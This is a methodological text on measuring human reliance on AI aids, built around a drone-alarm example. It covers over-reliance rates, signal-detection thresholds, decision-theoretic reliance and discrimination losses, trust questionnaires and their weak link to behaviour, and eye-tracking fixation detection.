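The estimates are also imprecise. The exact 95% interval for 6 out of 9 is 30% to 93%, and for 14 out of 19 it is 49% to 91%. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the AI was wrong about only two questions in each batch of six, so one person's relative self-reliance for a batch was based on at most two cases. Someone who initially got both questions wrong had no score, so an average over participants depends on how the researchers handled such people.

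He and colleagues used these measures to study overconfidence. Participants who overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly had a relative AI reliance of 27%, compared with 58% for those who estimated accurately. This is consistent with overconfident people rejecting good advice, but the researchers used the same six questions to measure both overconfidence and reliance. Anyone who rejected good advice got a lower score, and was therefore more likely to have overestimated it. Using a separate set of questions for each measure would have avoided this problem.

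### Three denominators for over-reliance

Published rates of over-reliance can differ a lot simply because researchers divide by different numbers. In the worked example there is also one window in which the user and the AI were both wrong from the start. The user therefore ends up accepting 6 of the AI's 20 wrong outputs, and rejecting 3 of its 180 right ones. All the rates below describe that same user:

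| Rate as a share of | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong outputs, or all right outputs | 6/20 = 30% | 3/180 = 2% |
| Initial disagreements where the AI was wrong, or where it was right | 5/19 = 26% | 3/9 = 33% |
| All initial disagreements | 5/28 = 18% | 3/28 = 11% |

The top row indicates that the user relies on the AI far too much, while the middle row indicates that the user's main fault is relying on it too little. Raees and Papangelis give the bottom row's formula in their appendix, but their main text defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which fits the top row better. Readers comparing two studies should look for the denominators first.

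Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of the 22 studies they reviewed reported over-reliance but only 8 reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Measurement in the wider literature is probably cruder, because the review left out studies that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy. The tasks in the review include loan approvals, hotel reviews and identifying birds, but none involve monitoring for alarms. Its conclusions therefore apply to advice that people are shown, and much less clearly to periods when no alarm sounds.

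Switching measures also discard every case in which the user and the AI agreed from the start, which is 172 of 200 windows in the worked example. Agreement can still influence the user in those windows. Someone who thinks drone 3 looks healthy may be reassured by the AI's silence and skip a second look that would have revealed the fault. Cabitza and colleagues, whose approach Raees and Papangelis call the *dominance view*, do classify these cases, and label a shared error that persists as "detrimental reliance". But the label doesn't show whether the AI's agreement caused the user to persist, which researchers can establish by comparing the same windows with and without the AI.

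Switching measures need a first answer from the user, so they suit a radiologist reading a scan better than someone facing an urgent alarm. For alarms, the four counts and an unaided block usually work better.

### How far the user's threshold moves

The compliance and silence scores that Wiczorek and Meyer used measure how far a user's criterion, c, moves when the alarm sounds and when it stays silent. On their own these scores don't show how far it ought to move. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, set out the standard calculation. The ideal threshold, β, is how many times more likely the evidence must be if there is a fault than if there isn't before the user should report one:

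β = [(1 − p) / p] × [value of leaving a safe drone alone / value of landing a faulty one]

Here p is the probability of a fault, and each value is the gain from making the right decision instead of the wrong one. If the two values are equal, β depends only on how likely a fault is. Without the AI, 10% of windows contain a fault, so β is 0.9/0.1 = 9. When the alarm sounds, half of the windows contain a fault, so β falls to 1. When the AI is silent, only 2 in 164 do, so β rises to 81. A user should therefore need very little evidence to land a drone after an alarm, but a great deal when the AI is silent.

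The criterion is the natural logarithm of β divided by the user's sensitivity: c = ln β / d′. For User C, whose sensitivity is 3.29, the ideal criterion is 0.67 when working alone, 0 after an alarm and 1.34 during silence. The ideal scores for compliance and for silence are therefore both 0.67.

The ideal shift depends only on how good the AI and the user are, because the penalties cancel out. If the penalty for ignoring a fault became ten times as large, all three thresholds would fall by the same amount and the distances between them would stay the same. For the AI in this task, the ideal shift is ln 9 / d′ in each direction, so a user with a sensitivity of 1 should shift by 2.2, more than three times as far as user C. The method is useful for comparing alarms, or novices with experts, because the researcher knows in advance how much each user should rely on each alarm. It assumes that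 the user's errors are independent of the AI's within faulty windows and within safe ones, and that the user's evidence follows two normal curves of equal width.

For user A, who lands every drone with an alarm and no others, c is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this correction, and with user C's counts rounded to whole numbers, the total distance between the alarm and silence criteria is 3.8 for user A, 2.4 for user B and 0.3 for user C. The order is correct, but user C's true shift is zero. The 0.3 arises because the AI missed only two faults. Threshold measures are misleading with so few errors, but they are worth computing when the AI makes dozens of errors of each kind.

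Measuring the two shifts separately can also reveal effects that a compliance rate would hide. In one experiment with enough errors to measure both, sixty students searched blurred grids of nine digits for a 3. They did 80 trials without help and 200 with a coloured cue, red for "target" and green for "no target". In two groups of 15, the green cues were right 90% of the time, while the red cues were right 95% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. Students in the 95% group relied on the green cues. In the 75% group, their threshold after a green cue did not differ significantly from their threshold without a cue, even though the green cues were just as accurate.

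False alarms therefore seem to damage reliance on silence as well as compliance. Compliance with the red cues, however, was similar whether 75% or 95% of the green cues were right, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. The students also saw an explicit green signal and received feedback after every trial, whereas a real alarm is silent when it detects nothing, and its misses may go unnoticed for hours. Response times showed the same pattern as the thresholds, but students' ratings of their own confidence did not.

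With the more accurate cues, the students' sensitivity in the final block was about 2.3. They would have done better by relying on the AI more, since always following the cues would have given them a sensitivity of 3.0.

### A measure that needs no ground truth

Without the ground truth, a drone company can't calculate thresholds or count wrong outputs. Douer and Meyer describe a measure that needs only a log of the AI's outputs and the user's decisions. It uses *entropy*, H, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits:

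user's share = H(decision given the AI's output) / H(decision)

The user's share is 0 if the AI's output completely determines what the user does, because knowing the output then removes all uncertainty about the decision. The share is 1 if the output gives no information about the decision. Douer and Meyer interpret the share as a measure of the user's causal responsibility for the result.

For the three users in the 200-window task, the shares are 0 for user A, 0.36 for user B and 0.77 for user C. User C ignores the AI and should arguably have a share of 1. The share is lower because user C and the AI both tend to recognise real faults, so the AI's output helps to predict what user C will do. The measure therefore has the same problem with coincidence as the agreement rate. It is useful for spotting people like user A in a log, and for tracking whether one person's share falls over several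 months of similar work, but a middling share isn't reliable evidence that someone depends on the AI.

### Relying too much or choosing the wrong cases

The usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance can contradict each other. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, people alone 80%, and people with the AI 85%. People would do better by always following the AI, so they seem to rely on it too little. But if most of their errors come from accepting wrong outputs, they count as over-relying under the outcome-based definition. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* points out this contradiction in published research and resolves it by separating how often people follow the AI from which cases they follow it in.

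The *reliance level* in this framework is the probability that a user chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own first answer. In the worked example it is 11/28, or 39%, the same as the switch fraction. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information.

Some information is available in every window, because the user knows which way the disagreement goes. The 28 disagreements divide like this:

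| First answer and AI output | Windows | AI right | User right |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sees no fault, alarm sounds | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| User sees a fault, AI is silent | 10 | 8 | 2 |

To be right as often as possible, this user should keep the first answer when an alarm contradicts it and change it when silence contradicts it, even though an alarm feels more urgent than silence. Faults are rare, so most of the "faults" that only the user sees are the user's mistakes.

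The framework compares four scores, shown here as correct decisions out of 200:

- The *baseline* is the better of always using one's own answer and always using the AI's. Here it is 190, from the user's own answers.
- The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score. Following the rule above gives 196.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real user does. With 11 switches, the best policy is to switch in all 10 silent cases and one of the alarm cases, which gives 195.1 on average.
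- The user's actual score is 191.

The AI could have improved the user's results by 6 decisions (196 − 190), but the user gained only 1 of them. *Reliance loss*, the share of this improvement lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, is (196 − 195.1)/6, or about 15%. *Discrimination loss*, the share lost by following it in the wrong cases, is (195.1 − 191)/6, or about 69%. The ideal reliance level is 10/28, or 36%, so the user follows the AI almost exactly as often as they should. This user could therefore gain a lot from an explanation of which disagreements to give way in, but would gain very little from being urged to trust the AI more or less.

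The result depends on how much the ideal decision-maker knows. A real user also sees how clear the video is, and might do better than 196. With perfect hindsight, the benchmark would be 199. The framework therefore calculates an upper limit that treats every case as unique and a lower limit that groups similar cases. Discrimination loss in this example is 67% even with hindsight, so the conclusion holds.

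The appropriate reliance level also depends on the penalties. If leaving a faulty drone in the air is ten times as bad as a needless landing, deferring to the alarm in the 10 silent cases adds 20 penalty units for the two real faults and saves only 8 for the needless landings avoided. The user should then never switch, and the appropriate reliance level drops from 36% to zero. Unlike the ideal threshold shift, which doesn't depend on the penalties, this level can't be calculated until someone has set a penalty for each kind of error.

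The framework has already changed the interpretation of some published experiments. Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI's answers helped people with law school admission questions, and suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyses their data and finds that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. Such an experiment can't show much about how well people combine their judgement with an AI's.

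A third reanalysis compares sequential protocols, in which people make their own prediction before seeing the AI's, with concurrent ones, in which they see the AI's prediction from the start. It uses data from Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, who asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. The sequential group had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore stop people from following an AI too often without helping them recognise its mistakes.

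This method needs a first answer to every case, explicit penalties, and enough data to estimate what an ideal decision-maker would do. It also treats the final decision as a choice between two answers, which suits deciding whether to land a drone but not adjusting its speed. A large discrimination loss could mean either that users misjudge the AI or that they misjudge themselves. The effort is probably justified for a company choosing between retraining its operators and redesigning the alarm. The four counts and an unaided block are enough to find out whether operators respond to the alarm at all.

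## Asking users how much they relied

A log records that the user landed drone 2, but not whether the user believed the alarm. The obvious way to find out is to ask, but "I relied on the alarm" can mean several things. One user may agree with that statement because the alarm made them open the video, and another because they landed the drone without opening it.

### Writing the items

Most questionnaires use a *Likert scale*, a row of numbered options that typically runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Consider again the user who no longer believes the rotor alarm, but lands drone 2 unchecked because drone 4 is drifting towards a no-fly zone. On a scale from 1 to 7, that user might answer five items like this:

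| Topic | Item | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The alarm determined my decision to land. | 7 | The user looked at nothing else. |
| Trust | I can count on this alarm to be right. | 2 | It has been false six times. |
| Agreement | I think drone 2 really has a rotor fault. | 3 | A fault is possible but unlikely. |
| Confidence | Landing was the right decision. | 6 | A needless landing costs little. |
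| Intention | Next time, I will land without checking. | 1 | The user expects to have more time. |

All five answers are honest, but their average of 3.8 doesn't describe anything about this user. Items like these therefore shouldn't be added up into a "reliance score".

Confidence questions need care because it isn't always clear whose ability the user is rating. Wiczorek and Meyer asked their students how confident they were in their decisions, first after working alone and again after working with an AI. With the better AI and feedback, average confidence rose from about 3.5 to 4 on a five-point scale. The researchers acknowledge that the second rating probably mixes confidence in oneself with confidence in the AI. Asking "How well would you have done without the alarm?" would separate the two.

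Reliance itself needs at least three items, because a user may follow every alarm but still watch the drones closely when it is silent:

- **Acting on alarms:** "When the alarm sounded, I landed the drone because of it."
- **Feeling safe in silence:** "While the alarm was silent, I felt safe not watching the drones."
- **Checking:** "Before deciding, I looked at the video to see whether the alarm was right."

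The silence item measures a feeling, but a user can feel safe and still keep scanning the readings. It therefore helps to add an item about behaviour, such as "While the alarm was silent, I stopped looking at the readings."

Where possible, the experimenter should ask for a count as well as a rating. "In how many of the last 10 alarms did you open the video?" has a correct answer, which the experimenter can check against the log. If the user says eight and the log shows four, the experimenter learns something about how well the user knows their own behaviour. "I often checked the video" can't be checked this way because "often" has no defined frequency.

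### When to ask

Asking users after every decision gets their answers while the memory is fresh, but it interrupts the task. In the 200-window task, which takes 67 minutes, a five-second question after every window would add 17 minutes. Asking only after the 36 alarms would add three minutes, but it would not measure how much users relied on the absence of an alarm. A reasonable compromise is to ask after every alarm and after a random sample of windows without one.

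Answering questions could also change what people do afterwards. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested this with 149 people who judged visual patterns with an AI's help. They varied the length of a trust questionnaire and whether participants filled it in before the first or second block of trials. Neither detectably changed how often participants agreed with the AI. This suggests that an occasional trust questionnaire has little effect, but it is much weaker evidence about asking "Did you check the video?" 36 times, because users may take the repeated question as an instruction to check. One group of users should therefore do the task without any questions, so that the experimenter can compare the logs.

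A questionnaire at the end interrupts nothing and has room for more items, which makes the score more reliable. If the items correlate with each other at r on average, the reliability of a scale with k items is roughly

reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r].

With r = 0.5, one item has a reliability of 0.5, three items have 0.75 and twelve have 0.92. But a scale given only at the end requires the user to summarise an hour from memory, and the last few alarms may count for too much. A single final score also can't show that reliance dropped sharply after the fourth false alarm and then recovered. Short scales after each block of 10 or 15 minutes reduce both problems.

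### What the established scales measure

Researchers often use a published scale instead of writing their own items. The best known is the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Its items cover, for example, whether the system is dependable and whether the user is wary of it, but not what the user did. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about using generative AI, describes how McGrath and colleagues validated a 12-item trust scale for current AI applications and developed a three-item version. The short version is practical to use between blocks. It also predicted people's intention to rely on an AI, but intention is still self-reported.

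Changing a scale's wording can change what it measures. Jian's scale asks about "the system", which a researcher might replace with "the alarm" or "the AI". *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) warns that researchers should retest a scale after any such change but rarely do.

*Complacency* scales measure a person's general tendency to monitor automated systems inadequately, although their name suggests something closer to reliance. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) point out that the original scale from the 1990s mostly measures trust in various machines. One item is about whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Their revised scale instead covers monitoring automation and using it to ease a heavy workload.

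Merritt and colleagues gave the new items to 475 people online and asked how often they would check an automated system in imaginary situations. The monitoring items correlated at −0.42 with complacency in these situations, and the workload items did not correlate significantly with it. But people who say monitoring is important will naturally also say they would monitor. The researchers suggest eye tracking as a stronger test.

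The same problem affects *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), which reports a correlation of 0.44 between a trust scale and how often people said they used generative AI. When both numbers come from the same questionnaire, they can correlate just because some people tend to give high ratings. A high score on any of these scales may be a reason to expect reliance, but measuring reliance requires a record of what the person did.

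### Analysing ratings

Ratings are *ordinal*, meaning that a 6 is higher than a 5, but the step from 5 to 6 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. The first step is therefore to plot how many people chose each number. A group where everyone answers 4 has the same mean as one where half answer 1 and half answer 7, but the second group contains two kinds of user.

People also use the rating scale differently. Suppose users D and E accept the same 25 of the 36 alarms and open the same 12 videos. When asked how much they relied on the alarm, D answers 3 and E answers 6. D is thinking of the 11 alarms they rejected and the videos they opened, while E is thinking of all the landings. A researcher with only the ratings would conclude that E relies on the alarm far more.

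Suppose both then switch to a worse alarm, and D's rating falls to 2 and E's to 5. Both ratings have dropped by the same amount, although their levels differ. So ratings are usually better for showing how one person's reliance changes than for comparing people.

An *ordinal mixed model* is a standard way to analyse such data. It estimates the odds that user i gives a rating above k on occasion j:

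ln [P(rating > k) / P(rating ≤ k)] = b × x + u − t

Here x is 1 for the worse alarm and 0 for the better one, b is the effect of the worse alarm, u is the user's general tendency to give high ratings, and t is the threshold between k and k + 1. Each step has its own estimated threshold, so the steps don't have to be equal.

For example, suppose the threshold between 4 and 5 is 0, b is −1, and u is −1.5 for user D and 1.5 for user E. With the worse alarm, D's chance of giving a rating above 4 falls from 18% to 8%, and E's falls from 82% to 62%. In the model, the alarm has the same effect b on both users, and the drops differ in size only because D and E have different values of u.

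The u term also accounts for the dependence between repeated answers from one user. If the worse alarm might affect some users more than others, b should vary between users too.

We can't tell from the model why u is higher for E, who may rely more on the alarm or may just tend to give high ratings. One remedy is to have everyone rate the same imaginary user, say someone who lands at 25 of 36 alarms and opens 12 videos. If D gives this person a 3 and E gives a 6, they use the scale differently. This assumes that people judge themselves by the standard they apply to others, which is doubtful for anyone anxious to look careful.

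Many researchers treat ratings as ordinary numbers, as Wiczorek and Meyer did with their five-point scales. This is unlikely to matter for a difference as large as the one they found in trust between their better and worse AI (3.3 against 2.3). It is riskier when most answers are at one end of the scale.

### Do ratings track behaviour?

In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a 2022 position paper on explainable AI, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues warn researchers who measure only trust or only reliance not to infer one from the other. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

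In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) reviewed 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and their observed use of automation. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though the 0.71 came from just six people. The mean was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in behaviour. The correlations averaged 0.13 for compliance and 0.21 for reliance on silence, a difference too small to mean much with such varied studies. A later version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also found a low average correlation, and Schrills and colleagues found notably low ones in their experiment.

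Measurement error accounts for some of this weakness. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.7 and the behavioural scores 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true one of about 0.25, which is still low.

Self-report questions seem to track reliance better when they ask about something closer to the behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used a scale of trust and willingness to believe the AI as its measure of subjective reliance, and scores correlated at 0.43 with how often people followed the AI's advice. People who used the underlying evidence more gave lower ratings, so the ratings reflected something about how they had decided. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in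 a conversational AI, and only trust in its competence predicted whether people changed their decision (a standardised effect of 0.21).

Far higher figures usually come from a different calculation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to the AI's answer, but it pooled interactions from all users, grouped them by trust level and correlated the group averages. If the chance of switching rose steadily from 35% at a trust level of 1 to 65% at 10, with equally many decisions at each level, the ten averages would lie on a straight line and have a correlation of 1, while the correlation between trust and individual decisions would be only 0.19. Both figures would be correct, but the first is a poor measure of how well one user's rating predicts what that user will do.

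### Trust in studies of alarms

Two experiments on alarms reached nearly opposite conclusions about which behaviour is linked to trust. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) had 88 people fly a simulated aircraft while a second system sent them signals. This second system was 90% or 60% reliable, and made mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. As expected, false alarms reduced compliance and misses reduced reliance on silence.

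Chancey and colleagues then used a *mediation analysis* to test whether trust linked the errors to the behaviour. They checked whether errors went with lower trust and whether, with the error rate held constant, lower trust went with less use of the system. Trust did link false alarms to compliance, but the evidence favoured no such link between misses and reliance on silence. When they looked separately at different grounds for trust, such as what users thought of the system's purpose, they found links to both behaviours, but only among participants for whom the risk was high. They concluded that compliance and reliance on silence don't simply reflect two types of trust. Because the researchers didn't randomly assign levels of trust, this analysis provides weaker evidence about causes than the measured effects of the errors do.

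Wiczorek and Meyer found the reverse. Trust after training correlated with later reliance on silence (r = 0.31) but not significantly with compliance. Self-confidence predicted neither behaviour, although Wiczorek and Meyer had expected people to rely on the AI when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves.

The correlation of 0.31 is probably less informative than it looks, because it combines people who used two different AIs. Those with the better AI trusted and relied on it more. Even if trust and behaviour were unrelated among people using the same AI, the group averages and spreads in the paper would produce a correlation of about 0.25. A trust rating may therefore be nearly useless for predicting which of two operators will neglect a silent alarm.

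In the same experiment, feedback doubled students' reliance on the better AI's silence, but their final trust ratings were almost identical with and without it (3.4 and 3.3). Asking only about trust would therefore have missed a large change in behaviour. The paper's abstract states that feedback increased trust, but its results show no significant effect on trust.

### When trust falls and reliance doesn't

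Ratings can also change more than behaviour does. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that a drop in reported trust doesn't consistently bring a matching drop in reliance. Their conclusion rests mainly on one of the six, a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which the AI made deliberate errors. Trust declined modestly, reliance declined less, and people still over-relied on the AI. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, Patton and Wickens similarly found that better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

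These comparisons depend on how researchers convert rating points and percentages of decisions into a common unit. It can also be sensible for trust to fall while reliance stays the same. If an AI's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%, users should trust it less, but a user who is right only 70% of the time alone, and can't tell which outputs are wrong, should still follow it every time. People may also be responding more to what they know about the system than to how they feel about it. Participants in Schrills and colleagues' experiment were told how reliable the AI was, and their rate of agreement with it roughly matched that figure.

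Some recent work finds no gap. In *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), 18 people operated a juice-mixing machine with instructions from an AI assistant in a headset. Three of the 16 instructions in the first task were wrong. Trust fell after that task and then levelled off, and people with higher trust had followed more of the wrong instructions. But the main analysis used a trust rating given after the errors. People who caught the assistant's mistakes had good reason to trust it less afterwards, so the correlation may show how behaviour affected trust. The two later tasks contained no wrong instructions, so they can't show whether over-reliance fell along with trust.

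### What only the user can report

Ratings sometimes show something that behaviour doesn't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, ratings and behaviour largely agreed. In one experiment, an AI that had always been right persuaded people 90% of the time on the final question, and participants rated its reliability 5.4 out of 7. An AI that had been right half the time persuaded them 55% of the time and was rated 4.3.

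In another experiment, some participants never learned the correct answers. A consistently wrong AI persuaded them about as often as a consistently right one (48% and 38%, not a significant difference), but their ratings of how deceptive the AI was did differ. They seem to have noticed something wrong without acting on it. An overseer who feels uneasy about an alarm but still obeys it may need only permission to overrule it, and looking at their decisions alone would not reveal this.

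Users can also explain why they rely on an AI. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI as error-prone and poor at mathematics but relied on it because it was available when human experts weren't. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". A drone operator might say they land at every alarm because their manager once reprimanded them for ignoring one.

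Questions can also measure how dependent operators feel on the alarm. Two operators may respond to every alarm in the same way, though one could manage the shift without it and the other would panic. Asking "How well could you do this job if the alarm failed?" can reveal this difference before the alarm fails. *Beyond AI Literacy* recommends keeping such dependency separate from trust and reliance behaviour, and describes a different scale for each.

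Users can't report what they never noticed. Someone who gradually stops scanning when the alarm is silent has no moment to remember, and may sincerely say that they watched the drones throughout. Hindsight also distorts answers, since a user who learns that an alarm was false may then recall having had doubts. The experimenter can avoid this by collecting the rating before revealing the result.

Users' wish to look careful is harder to remove, especially when an employer might see their answers. Wording such as "There isn't always time to open the video. How often did you decide without it?" can make the less flattering answer easier to give. Keeping answers confidential also helps. But users who know that good operators check will still be tempted to say they did, so the most useful questions about checking are those whose answers the experimenter can compare with a log of opened videos.

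## Recording gaze and computing fixations, dwell time and revisits

An eye tracker can show that a user looked at the video of drone 3, whereas a log can show only that they opened it. The tracker's raw output is a list of gaze positions, often 60 to 250 per second. The researcher has to turn that list into something like "the user looked at the video twice, for 1.25 seconds in total", and each step involves choices that can change the result.

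### How an eye tracker estimates gaze

Most eye trackers film the eye while shining infrared light at it. The light leaves a small, bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. When the eye turns, the centre of the pupil moves across the camera image more than the reflection does, so the distance between the two shows which way the eye is pointing. Ban, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Advances in Materials, Sensors, and Integrated Systems for Monitoring Eye Movements*, describe this and machine learning as the two main methods for screen-based tracking.

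*Calibration* converts that distance into a position on the screen. The user looks at targets in known places while the software records the distance for each one. Suppose the horizontal distance is 4 camera pixels when the user looks at the centre of the screen and 14 when they look 10° to the right. A distance of 9 pixels then means they are looking about 5° to the right. Real calibrations use more targets and more complicated curves.

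A *validation* then tests the calibration by comparing estimated gaze positions with the true positions of a set of targets. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of problem in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*. *Inaccuracy* is the offset between the estimated and the true gaze position, *imprecision* is how much the estimates scatter while the eye is still, and *data loss* is the share of samples that are missing. They advise measuring all three in every recording, because the manufacturer's figures may not hold for a particular room, task or user. In the drone task, the validation targets should cover the places where the alarm, the video and the telemetry will appear. A second validation at the end shows whether the estimates have drifted.

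When the pupil shrinks, its centre usually shifts slightly, and the tracker records a gaze movement that never happened. This is a particular problem for research on alarms, because a bright pop-up alarm can make the pupil shrink just when the researcher most needs accurate gaze data. Keeping the screen's brightness roughly constant should reduce this error.

### Choosing a tracker

Researchers give inaccuracy in degrees of visual angle. On a screen at distance d, an angle θ covers

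size = 2 × d × tan(θ/2).

The next table applies this to a user sitting 60 cm from a monitor that is 53 cm wide and 1,920 pixels across. The figure for the laboratory tracker is a typical one from *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026). The other two are manufacturers' figures that Niehorster and colleagues quote.

| Tracker | Inaccuracy | On the screen | In pixels |
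|---|---|---|---|
| Good laboratory tracker | 0.5° | 0.5 cm | 19 |
| Pupil Neon glasses | 1.8° | 1.9 cm | 68 |
| Pupil Invisible glasses | 4.6° | 4.8 cm | 175 |

A screen-mounted tracker usually gives gaze positions directly in screen coordinates, so it suits a user who sits at one monitor. Choi and Jang (2024) note in *User Experience Study of the Patient Monitoring Systems Based on Usability Testing* that eye-tracking glasses are preferable when the user or the screen moves a lot. But glasses record gaze relative to the head, on video from a forward-facing camera, and the monitor's position in that video changes whenever the user turns. Researchers can attach printed markers to the monitor so that software can locate it, or they can label the video by hand, which took nine minutes per minute of recording in one study that Hooge and colleagues cite.

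Webcam trackers need no special hardware, so researchers can use them to study many people at home. *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards* compares one such system with a laboratory tracker. But cameras, lighting and seating differ between homes, so researchers need to validate the tracker for each user.

The best eye tracker depends on how fine a distinction the researcher needs. Nyström, Hooge and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3*, note that a very basic tracker is enough to tell whether someone looked left or right. Distinguishing a drone's video from its telemetry panel is not much harder if the two are far apart. But if the panel has eight readings in rows 1 cm apart, a good laboratory tracker can only just separate neighbouring rows, and glasses can't. Niehorster and colleagues describe a study of eye contact in which the glasses were off by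 1.7° to 3.4° and the partner's eyes and mouth were less than 3° apart, so the researchers recorded only whether people looked at the face. A drone researcher using glasses should likewise treat the telemetry panel as one area.

The sampling rate matters less. At 60 samples per second (60 Hz), the tracker records a position every 17 ms, so it can misplace the start or end of a look by about that much. This error is small for a look of 300 ms, but it would be serious for studying the speed of the eye movements themselves.

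### Finding the fixations

The eye mostly rests on one spot for a few tenths of a second (a *fixation*), then jumps to another (a *saccade*). Software usually finds fixations in the list of gaze positions by detecting either samples close together or periods when gaze moves slowly.

The first approach uses *dispersion*, D, which *Review and Evaluation of Eye Movement Event Detection Algorithms* defines as

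D = [max(x) − min(x)] + [max(y) − min(y)],

where x and y are the horizontal and vertical gaze positions in a short stretch of samples. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a stretch as long as the shortest permitted fixation, say 100 ms, and calculate D.
2. If D is above the threshold, move the stretch along by one sample and try again.
3. If D is below the threshold, keep adding samples until it rises above it.
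4. Record everything except the last sample as one fixation, and start again from there.

The threshold is usually 0.5° to 1° and the minimum duration 100 to 200 ms, although *PyTrack*, a free analysis toolkit, uses 50 ms.

Suppose a user looks at a drone's front rotor for 200 ms and then at its rear rotor, 0.6° to the right, for another 200 ms. At each rotor, the samples spread over 0.2° horizontally and 0.1° vertically, so D is 0.3°. For both rotors together, D is 0.9°. A threshold of 0.5° gives two fixations, but a threshold of 1° gives one. The total looking time is almost the same either way.

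The second approach calculates the speed of gaze between successive samples and treats slow periods as fixations. *The impact of presentation modes on mental rotation processing* used a limit of 30° per second and kept only periods of 100 to 700 ms. The 700 ms maximum would discard a long stare at one rotor. Noise also affects this method, particularly at high sampling rates. At 250 Hz the samples are 4 ms apart, so a random error of 0.12° between two of them looks like a movement at 30° per second and can split a fixation in two. At 60 Hz the error would have to be 0.5°. Smoothing the data first reduces the effect of noise.

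According to *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025), the choice of method matters little if the method is sensitive enough and the researcher requires fixations to last at least 60 ms and saccades to cover at least 1°. But poor settings can reverse a finding. *Parsing eye-tracking data of variable quality to provide accurate fixation duration estimates* describes work by Shic and colleagues in which fixations on faces were longer than fixations on coloured blocks when the dispersion threshold was below 3°, but shorter when it was above 3°. This is an extreme case, because 3° is higher than researchers recommend for adults. Researchers could also set a threshold for each user, but *Gazepath* warns that it may then be unclear whether users differ in their gaze or only in their thresholds.

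Moving objects cause a bigger disagreement between the two methods. If a drone crosses the video at 5° per second and the user follows it for two seconds, their gaze never rests. Software with a dispersion threshold of 1° ends a "fixation" every 200 ms and counts ten, while software with a speed limit of 30° per second counts one. For such cases, Hooge, Nyström and colleagues recommend skipping fixations and adding up the gaze samples in each area, which gives a looking time that doesn't depend on how fixations are detected.

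### Drawing the areas of interest

In the drone task, the researcher needs areas of interest for the alarm panel, the video, the telemetry and the response buttons. Gaze that falls anywhere else gets the label "none". The buttons need their own area because users tend to look at a button before they click it. If the "land" button is inside the alarm panel, looks at the button will count as looks at the alarm.

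Each area should extend beyond the visible edge of the panel by at least the tracker's inaccuracy. For a laboratory tracker, that is about 0.5 cm on each side, so neighbouring panels have to be at least 1 cm apart to keep their areas from overlapping. For the Neon glasses, they have to be nearly 4 cm apart. The margin should match the largest error the researcher will accept in any participant, because a margin based on the average error will be too narrow for many participants.

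What a missing fixation means also depends on how far a user can look from an object and still recognise it. Hooge and colleagues suggest a simple test in which an observer follows the tip of a pen as the experimenter moves it away from the object, and says when they can no longer identify the object. The experimenter repeats this in several directions, and also moves the pen towards the object from far away. Users can notice a large alarm without looking at it, as in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, but a battery reading surrounded by other numbers may be legible only when they look straight at it. In that case, a missing fixation is good evidence that the user didn't read it.

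Ideally the researcher draws the areas before seeing the data, then repeats the analysis with slightly smaller and larger ones. A finding that users check the video more with one alarm than another isn't reliable if it appears only when the margin is exactly 0.5 cm.

A pop-up alarm has an area only while it is on the screen. If it covers part of the video, fixations on that part count toward the alarm until the pop-up closes. Fixations on the same spot before the alarm appears count toward whatever was displayed there. Other areas shouldn't overlap, because a fixation in the overlap would count twice. A researcher who wants to study both the whole video and the rotor within it can run two separate analyses.

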